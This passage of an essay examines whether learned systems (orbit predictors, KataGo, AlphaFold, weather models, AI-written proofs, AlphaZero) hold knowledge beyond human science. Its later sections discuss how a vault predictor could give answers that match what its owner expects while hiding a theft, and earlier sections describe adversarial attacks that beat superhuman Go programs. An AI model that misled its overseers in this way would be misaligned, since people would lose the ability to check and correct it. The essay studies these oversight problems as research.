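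Next they trained it on the size of the force in a larger set of solar systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Five samples of solar systems produced five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force is proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and doesn't depend on distance. The same program found the correct law every time when given the answers of a simple method that knew the true masses, positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned "task-specific heuristics" rather than a single law.

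One objection to this test is that the force depends on the planet's mass, which the network could hardly have learned from the orbits because it has almost no effect on them. Vafa and colleagues partly addressed this by revealing the force at two points in each test system. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and its answers again implied a nonsensical law.

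The researchers ran a smaller test on three language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received 450 positions and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. Most of the results were poor. All three models had surely met Newton's law in their training text, but the prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so they had to recognise that the law applied. Developers have since released much stronger models, and we can conclude little about those from this test.

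In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) partly reversed the main result by changing the network's inputs, not its size. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens and had to learn which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on them. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise in training to make the networks less sensitive to small errors.

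What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. When they could see 100, probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well. When they could see only two, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. The reason is clear from an approximate formula for the next position,

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

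The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term corrects for its acceleration a towards the sun, caused by the force. A network given only two positions can calculate little else, whereas one given 100 can fit an ellipse and predict the planet's path along it.

The networks with 100 positions made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Lower loss therefore favoured Kepler over Newton, which is awkward for the argument from reward. Liu and colleagues limited the network to two positions because they knew Newton's equation needs only two, so the network had help from human science. They also had to know about forces to look for them.

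But Kepler's ellipses are hardly a trick in these simulations, where a single planet circles a fixed sun and every orbit really is an ellipse. Newton's law would predict better only if something disturbed the orbit, such as a passing star. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network representing forces would cope better with situations far outside its training. If so, training on such situations would make forces worth learning, as the theorems suggest.

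### Go programs that lose to odd strategies

Go is a good test of whether very high performance removes this kind of weakness. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an opponent trained specifically to beat it. The opponent gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the threat. The attack can work even when KataGo runs 10 million steps of search before each move, although 64 are enough for superhuman play. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and beat several superhuman programs.

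Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences against the attack, and all of them failed, although people can easily explain to beginners how to defend against it. KataGo's developers had already added positions from the attack to its training. The program learned to beat the original attacker, but a new version of the attack won 56 per cent of games against the May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo used 65,536 steps of search per move. Switching to a different type of network didn't remove the weakness either.

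For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo and an attacker against each other for nine rounds. The final program could beat all the earlier attackers. They then trained a new attacker with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train the program, and it won 81 per cent of games when the program used 512 steps of search. Most of the successful attacks still involved a ring. The rings differed in size, position or the stones inside, but these differences would barely matter to a person.

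Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the problem. An opponent that plays exactly as the program does may never expose that its way of judging groups of stones fails for rings. The program has low regret against itself but high regret against some other opponents, so the theorems don't guarantee that it has an accurate model of the whole game. But adding variety didn't solve the problem. In each round, the program learned to deal with the attacks it had seen, but it didn't form the general concept that an amateur picks up quickly. The theorems establish what a fully robust agent would have to know, but not how much variety it takes to produce one.

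A Go program can be wrong about rings and still judge almost every ordinary position better than a professional, so these defeats don't show that people understand the game better. Learned systems may also have flaws of this kind and still make real discoveries, such as those in work on proteins, weather and mathematics. But the defeats do mean that excellent average results are poor evidence about the unusual cases an attacker would look for. In Go, everyone can at least see who lost. If a program made an equally bad mistake about a chemical plant or a vault, its overseer might see no sign of it.

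## What learned systems have found ahead of human science

Learned systems now predict protein shapes and the weather better, on most measures, than programs that people wrote from physical principles. In mathematics, being ahead means proving something first, and developers claimed that their learned systems produced hundreds of proofs in the second half of 2026 that nobody had found before. All three fields also offer some evidence about whether a system can have knowledge that people can't grasp.

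### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids and from similar chains in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network learned to use such clues by training on a public archive of structures that biologists had found by experiment.

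In a contest called CASP, programs predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters have worked out but not yet published. One score is the average of the percentages of positions in the chain that a program places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right spot. AlphaFold's median score in 2020 was 92.4. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that its median error along the chain's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best program's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

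AlphaFold does worse on proteins unlike those it learned from. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related chains to compare. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues generated hundreds of thousands of predictions for proteins that switch between two shapes. AlphaFold succeeded with 35 per cent of the proteins that were probably in its training data, but with only one of seven that weren't.

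AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to small molecules such as drugs. In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) tested it and similar programs on an enzyme that binds ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that hold the ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which should have removed most of the attraction. The programs still put the ATP in the same pocket. The programs had apparently learned that this enzyme binds ATP, but not what makes it bind.

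Other evidence suggests that AlphaFold did learn some physics. In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022) gave it candidate shapes without any related chains, and it could still tell good candidates from bad ones. They think it learned an approximation of the energy that a protein minimises when it folds. But a protein's final shape doesn't explain how it folded. In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested several structure predictors and found that they predicted the folding route worse than a trivial method that used features such as the chain's length. Biologists now have far more shapes to work with, but their theory of folding hasn't improved much.

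### Weather

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change over the next few minutes. A learned model is trained on past weather instead of being given such equations. DeepMind's GraphCast learned from about four decades of weather, as reconstructed by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). It takes the current weather and the weather six hours earlier, predicts the weather six hours ahead, and then repeats the process on its own predictions.

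Forecasters measure improvement with a skill score, the proportion by which a forecast reduces the error of a reference forecast. If the reference is typically wrong by 2.0 degrees and a new model by 1.6, the new model's skill is 1 − 1.6/2.0, or 20 per cent. *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) found that DeepMind's GraphCast was more accurate than ECMWF's best single physics-based forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. GenCast, a later DeepMind model, estimates probabilities by producing many possible forecasts. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that it beat ECMWF's equivalent on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 targets. ECMWF began running a learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025, and reported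 gains of up to 20 per cent on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

The results are worse for weather more extreme than anything in the training data. For *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong cyclones (categories 3 to 5) from the training data of a model called FourCastNet, then tested it on category 5 cyclones. Its forecasts of ordinary weather were about as good as before, but it couldn't forecast the category 5 cyclones accurately. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill at forecasting them there, so it could generalize to some extent from strong storms in other basins, but not from weaker storms to stronger ones.

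In *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a similar weakness when they compared GraphCast and other learned models with ECMWF's physics-based model on real cases of record heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all lead times, and the learned models tended to predict too few records and underestimate how extreme they were. A public authority deciding whether to evacuate a city would care more about accuracy in these cases than about average accuracy.

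Learned weather models do more than memorise maps, though. Hakim and Masanam (2024), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, added disturbances such as a patch of steady heating in the tropics to a model called Pangu-Weather, and the simulated atmosphere responded much as physical theory predicts. The model had learned some real regularities, even if nobody can read a new law of weather from its parameters. The same was true of the network that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law. The weather models also depend on human physics, because ECMWF used a physics-based model to reconstruct the past weather they learned from, and usually uses one to estimate the current weather they start from.

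### A proof about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an unreleased system had proved that it can. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 copies of the model worked on the problem for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step.

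Mathematicians who spoke to the broadcaster NPR two weeks later thought the proof was correct but had learned very little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He expected it could help the field after serious rewriting.

Even someone who worked through the paper wouldn't be reading the proof that the computer checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the two differ in several places. At one point the paper controls a function using four more derivatives than the result requires, while the Lean code uses five and reaches its bound by a different sum. At another, the Lean code proves a different bound by a substantively different argument. The three researchers don't claim that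 the written proof is wrong. Hansen believes that the Lean code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

The result put the system ahead of human mathematicians, but perhaps not by much. Martin Hairer, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, told NPR that everyone had expected this to be the next solved of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026) also reports that the proof seems to qualify for the prize only through a controversial loophole. On 20 November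 Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger result, in which no outside force acts on the fluid. Two days later, nobody outside their team had checked it, according to the Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. If each group answers one problem, the success rate is very roughly one in ten. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) cites an outside count that the results covered 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. These figures count claims, only some of which have been independently checked.

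Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results came with Lean proofs. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and conceded that those without Lean proofs might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts, none with a Lean proof, the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI later corrected other manuscripts whose errors had undermined their conclusions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the manuscripts to be right or fixable, but thought that some of the unchecked proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

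Specialists also disagreed about whether the manuscripts were readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten, in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

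Several mathematicians suspected that the model had posed some of the questions itself. Those questions were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae. If the mathematicians are right, this bears on whether such a system could do science by itself, because the model was deciding what to investigate, which is part of what physicists once had to do without anyone's help.

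OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published a proof that implies the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle in every direction, in any number of dimensions. It also published a disproof, with a Lean proof, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast a computer can solve certain logic puzzles. SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis in 1999 are examining the result but stress that their involvement doesn't certify it. The third result, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, remains only a claim, because OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists decide whether it is correct.

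### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A formula predicts the number of primes below x well on average, and its error behaves like a sum of waves, one for each "zero" of a certain function. If a zero has real part β, the height of its wave grows in proportion to x^β. According to the hypothesis, β is ½ for all the zeros that matter. At x = 10²⁰, a wave with β = 0.6 would be about 100 times as high as a comparable wave with β = ½, because (10²⁰)^0.1 = 100.

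One of OpenAI's October manuscripts claimed a weaker version of the hypothesis, that no zero has a β above ⅞. Earlier proofs had excluded only a region that gets thinner for zeros further out. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote that a human who did this would instantly win a Fields Medal. People then began to work through the argument. In November, *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gave a proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis and cited OpenAI's two preprints on the subject. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he reduced OpenAI's 49 pages to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*.

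On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Anthropic's Claude. He published it as about 17.4 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof, after running several independent checkers. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes them as having "full confidence" in the proof. It is much better confirmed than most of the October manuscripts. By early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't decided whether to award its prize.

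The proof combined human and machine work. In his announcement, Alpöge says that he had two ideas from a simpler problem and guided Claude to a situation where they might work. He says Claude then "far outpaced" him. Its most surprising suggestion was to chain together about √X transformations called theta lifts, where X is the length of the sum over primes. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge admits in a footnote that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge, but said that having a proof is now quite different from understanding it.

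Outsiders have nevertheless worked out the overall plan. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides it into 14 components. The hard part bounds certain sums over primes by only slightly more than √x, across long ranges of x. If a zero had a β above ½, its wave would eventually exceed that bound, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the function then rules out zeros with β below ½.

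*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short version of the second part of this argument that needs only the sums at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on. It doesn't derive the ceiling itself. The note is six pages long, and according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Holtz wrote it with the help of ChatGPT. So people can now follow why the hypothesis would be true if the ceiling holds, but the reason it holds is still mostly in the long proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford, another Fields medallist, noted that no human yet fully understands the whole proof.

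A human mathematician may have proved the hypothesis just as quickly. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shared parts of a 900-page proof, written without AI, with other mathematicians. They are still working through it, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. If his proof is correct, the hypothesis was within human reach, even though Claude's proof was certified first.

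### When people already had the answer

A system can seem ahead of science when it has only found something people already knew. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists these problems, replied that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains. Finding them was useful, but it wasn't a mathematical discovery. Some of the results in the 722 manuscripts also repeated other people's work, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*.

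Credit is harder to assign when the earlier work is unpublished. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. According to The New York Times, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the credit Claude deserves depends on what it added. A fair test would give the same question to a copy of the model that had never seen the group's findings. Buckmaster and Alpöge similarly allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas for the Navier–Stokes proof, which OpenAI denies. If they are right, the proof could still be correct, but it would be weaker evidence that a system can get ahead of people without their help.

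### Undigested or ungraspable?

Nothing in these three fields is clearly beyond human understanding. AlphaFold predicts shapes and GraphCast predicts temperatures, both of which people understand. But people don't have an account of how the networks reach their answers. That could be because no readable account exists or because nobody has found one yet, and we can't tell which from how good the predictions are.

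The mathematical proofs are better evidence because people have started to shorten them. miho's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that five days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic staff and Claude had cut the 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Most of the original length therefore wasn't essential, and Alpöge himself said the code was "full of garbage". At ten words a line, a full-time reader would need nearly six years for the original and about six days for the short version.

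Apart from its length, a machine's proof can be hard to understand because the reader lacks context. Mathematicians usually try many approaches that fail, and so learn which steps of the final argument matter and which are technicalities. Terence Tao calls this surrounding knowledge a "penumbra", according to Superinteressante, and it influences how people write their papers. Someone reading a machine's proof may have to build up this knowledge from nothing. That takes time, but it's only a practical limit. Every step of a Lean proof follows rules that people wrote, so people can understand each one.

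These results are only partly reassuring. Famous problems attract people willing to spend weeks on a proof, but hundreds of less famous results may never have such readers, so practical limits could last indefinitely. The systems also had to state their results in terms that mathematicians or Lean would accept. A model with concepts that people couldn't grasp would have had to translate them into human ones or leave them out, so we shouldn't expect to find them in its proofs.

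## Whether people can be taught what a system knows

To find out whether a system has concepts that people lack, researchers have to look inside it or try to teach people what it has learned, because its finished proofs have to be in human terms. Optimists expect this to work because they think the structure of the world leads any capable learner to roughly the same concepts. Pessimists expect an ontology mismatch, in which nothing inside the system plainly corresponds to human concepts.

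### Concepts that any learner might find

The optimistic view is called the natural abstraction hypothesis, and the AI safety researcher John Wentworth has done much to develop it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies can learn a new word from a few examples. The babies must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they heard the word, which suggests that people divide the world into similar categories before they learn the words for them.

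But similar predictions don't guarantee similar concepts. Suppose two neighbouring towns both get rain on 40 per cent of days, neither does on 40 per cent, and only one does on 20 per cent. One forecaster explains this by a weather front present on half of all days. With a front, each town has an 89 per cent chance of rain, independently of the other, and without one it has an 11 per cent chance. Another forecaster has no concept of a front and uses the weather in the first town to predict the weather in the second. The two forecasters give the same probabilities for every combination of rain and sunshine. Yet knowing whether it rained in the first town doesn't tell you for certain whether there was a front, or vice versa.

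Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which this can't happen. A latent variable is something in a model that the model's user doesn't observe directly, like the front. For two observations X₁ and X₂, a latent variable Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
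- Redundancy: either observation is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

The weather front meets the mediation condition but not the redundancy condition. The temperature of a gas that has settled in a closed container meets both. Any reasonably large portion of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature. Once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing about how the molecules in one portion move by observing those in a distant portion.

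The main theorem concerns two agents who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and who each have latent variables that meet the mediation condition. If one agent's latent is natural, it is a function of whatever latents the other agent uses, because those latents must carry all the information X₁ and X₂ share, and a natural latent contains only shared information. An agent that tracked every molecule would therefore have enough information to work out the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that only natural latents are guaranteed to be a function of the other agent's latents. The other agent might use X₁ or X₂ itself as its latent, so a concept that can always be translated must be recoverable from either one.

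The theorem allows for small errors. If someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process, the two results will nearly always agree unless the coin is close to fair. On average, one batch of tosses leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the result of the other, compared with 1 bit for a single fair toss. Someone who thinks only in terms of the coin's exact bias can therefore recover the cruder concept "mostly heads" to within about 0.12 bits.

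Natural latents don't always exist. The two rainy towns have none, because rain in one never establishes anything for certain about the other. A more serious problem for oversight is that the theorem requires the agents to make the same predictions, and a system ahead of science predicts some things differently from people. For the diamond's presence to be a natural latent over two stretches of video, each stretch alone would have to reveal whether the diamond was there, and with a perfect fake on the pedestal neither does. A jeweller's examination would reveal it, but the theorem doesn't apply to that observation either, because the owner expects the jeweller to find a real diamond and the predictor expects a fake.

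### Do networks become more alike?

Other researchers have looked for shared concepts by comparing trained networks. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever data they learn from. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and the networks supposedly reconstruct the world that produces them.

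Huh and colleagues tested this with captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly, its "nearest neighbours". They did the same for the captions with a language model, then measured how much the two lists of neighbours overlapped. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks. They also compared 78 vision networks and found that those that did well on many tasks were more alike than those that did badly.

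They suggest three reasons for convergence. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also prove a result for an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. Certain networks learn to represent two observations a and b as similar to the degree

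log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

plus a constant, where P(a, b) is the probability of finding them close together in the data. If a and b appear together eight times as often as they would by chance, this is ln 8, or about 2.1. Pictures and descriptions of the same events appear together equally often, so a network trained on either would learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't match up so neatly. No picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", for example, and no sentence conveys everything about a solar eclipse.

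The highest overlap between vision and language models was only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment. With 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours for each, two unrelated networks would share about 10/1,023 of their neighbours, or 0.01. So the networks agreed on about 1.6 neighbours in ten, far more than the 0.1 expected by chance but still a minority.

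Some of the apparent convergence came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports that many similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of dimensions each network uses to represent its inputs. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. Two 24-layer networks allow 576 comparisons, and two 48-layer networks allow 2,304.

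To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the best score many times. This gave a threshold τ that unrelated data would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They then replaced each raw score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with 0 if s was below the threshold. A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5, for example, becomes 0.2. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. On one common measure of overall similarity, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For overlap between neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed about which items were close to each other but not about how close they were, like two maps that show the same towns as neighbours but put different distances between them.

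Gröger and colleagues consider this to refine the original hypothesis rather than refute it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, are more critical, because overlap between neighbours is one of the weakest forms of agreement and the hypothesis claims one of the strongest. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that the same evidence would appear if networks trained on large datasets merely developed similar useful structures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is also no consensus on what the networks are converging towards.

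Even complete convergence among networks wouldn't show that people could learn what the networks know. Most of these networks were trained on pictures people took and sentences people wrote, and developers often try to make AI systems resemble humans, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Huh and colleagues also expect convergence only for systems that have to do many tasks. A specialised system might do better with shortcuts, or with "effective representations detached from reality". AlphaFold and GraphCast are specialised, so the argument for convergence is weakest for some of the systems furthest ahead of science.

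### Three kinds of mismatch

Christiano and colleagues describe three ways a system's ontology might differ from ours. One is that the system might represent the world at a lower level. It might represent only atoms, for instance, while people think in terms of solid objects and liquids. This is a good mental picture, but they doubt that such a deep disagreement about physics is likely.

The system might instead work at a higher level, making long-term forecasts about a society from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any individual believes or wants. It could probably still predict what a given person would say. But if someone asked it what that person believed, it might respond by predicting how people would answer that question, since it would have no representation of the person's beliefs to translate.

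Christiano and colleagues worry most about a "messy" mismatch, in which the system's internal workings don't resemble any abstraction a person would recognise. They think the language models of 2021 may already have been partly like this, since researchers could recognise some of the computations inside them but failed to recognise many others. A network with the "fractured" understanding that Freeborn describes could be another example. Translating a description of atoms into one of solid objects is laborious but follows a rule, whereas thousands of overlapping fragments might each need a separate rule.

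### Adopting the machine's model

If gradient descent learns faster than science does, people could perhaps use it to improve their own understanding. Christiano and colleagues consider a proposal called imitative generalisation, which would work roughly as follows:

1. Define a large set of possible changes to how people model the world.
2. Train a system to predict what forecasts a person, with help from AI assistants, would make after adopting any given change.
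3. Search for the change that leads to the most accurate forecasts.
4. Give this improved model to a person, who uses it to run the vault and to answer questions about what happened there.

In the hopeful case, the vault's owner would learn some new facts about transistors and keep the old concepts of diamonds and robbers. The owner could then recognise a theft that exploits those facts. But the search selects only for accurate forecasts, and the most accurate model might not use the concepts of diamonds or robbers at all. In that case, the owner could forecast every pixel on the screen and still not know how to tell whether the diamond is in the room.

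The owner could keep the old model alongside the new one, but would need to know which parts of the new model correspond to a diamond. Christiano and colleagues hope that a correct correspondence might be easy to recognise. They imagine that aliens are simulating our universe and give us the program, a computer to run it, and a way to watch ourselves in it. Discovering the program's rules by ordinary science might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the program, people could try different ways of matching its parts to familiar things, and the right one might "click into place" after a few years.

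Codebreakers rely on something similar. They can recognise the right key for a long message because the wrong keys produce gibberish. But a wrong translation of the predictor's model can still make sense. The human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video, gives sensible answers that would fit the owner's expectations better than the truth would. Christiano and colleagues don't regard the hope as a solution, because they want a procedure for recognising the right correspondence in any model and don't have one.

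### Chess concepts for grandmasters

Chess has provided the most direct evidence on these questions, because AlphaZero learned the game without seeing any human play. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained probes on its network and found many concepts that human players use, such as king safety. This supports the optimists, since AlphaZero had nobody to copy these concepts from. But these probes can find only concepts that researchers have already defined.

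Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the same program for concepts that human players don't have. They began with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. One version was 75 rating points stronger than the other, so these positions probably involved something that the program had learned late in its training. For each position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences that it had considered and rejected. They looked for a direction v in the network's internal activity such that

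v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity during the preferred sequence and z⁻ is the activity during a rejected one. They chose the direction that did this with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave out irrelevant components. Such a direction represents a plan, or part of one, and the researchers didn't have to name it first.

They then discarded most of the candidates. To test whether a concept was teachable, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and checked whether this student chose the right moves in new positions. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. To test whether the remaining ones were new, they took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and measured how well they could reconstruct each concept from the network's activity on each set. They kept a concept only if the reconstruction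 was better for AlphaZero's games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts. About 1.7 per cent of the original candidates were left.

Four grandmasters took part in the teaching experiment, three of them with ratings between 2700 and 2800, close to the top of the game. Each first tried to find the best moves in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for the same puzzles, without anyone explaining the concepts in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts.

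All four players improved, from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42, and from 38 to 44. The first three had 12 puzzles at each stage. The fourth had 16, and solved one more after the lesson than before it. Together, the four solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it.

In a position that illustrates one of the concepts, AlphaZero moves a bishop forward to provoke its opponent into advancing a pawn, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it immediately. Players already knew this trick, but the reason for it was less familiar. The advanced pawn weakens the protection around the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice possible several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles and two of them in the last four. Another player, who studied a different concept,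 found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed the right move in one after it.

With so few puzzles, the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The new puzzles may have been easier than the old ones, and there was no comparison group of grandmasters who studied ordinary positions, so some of the gain may have come from practice. But the scores may also underestimate what the players learned. A move counted as correct only if AlphaZero chose it, and the players often mentioned that move in their comments before rejecting it.

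Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge beyond what people know but not beyond what they can grasp. This seems right for the concepts they tested. By de Regt and Dieks's standard, a player who can recognise the right plan in a new position without calculating every line has understood something. But they looked only for concepts that a single direction could represent, and chose those that were easy to teach to another network. Messy concepts would probably have failed at one of these stages, so we can infer little from their absence about whether AlphaZero has any.

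The concepts also mostly combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. Schut and colleagues suspect that human players are held back by rules of thumb, such as bringing the king to safety early, which AlphaZero follows only when they help. If so, these players mainly needed to unlearn a habit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that machines can correct experts than that they can teach people concepts not built from familiar ideas.

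### What people have learned so far

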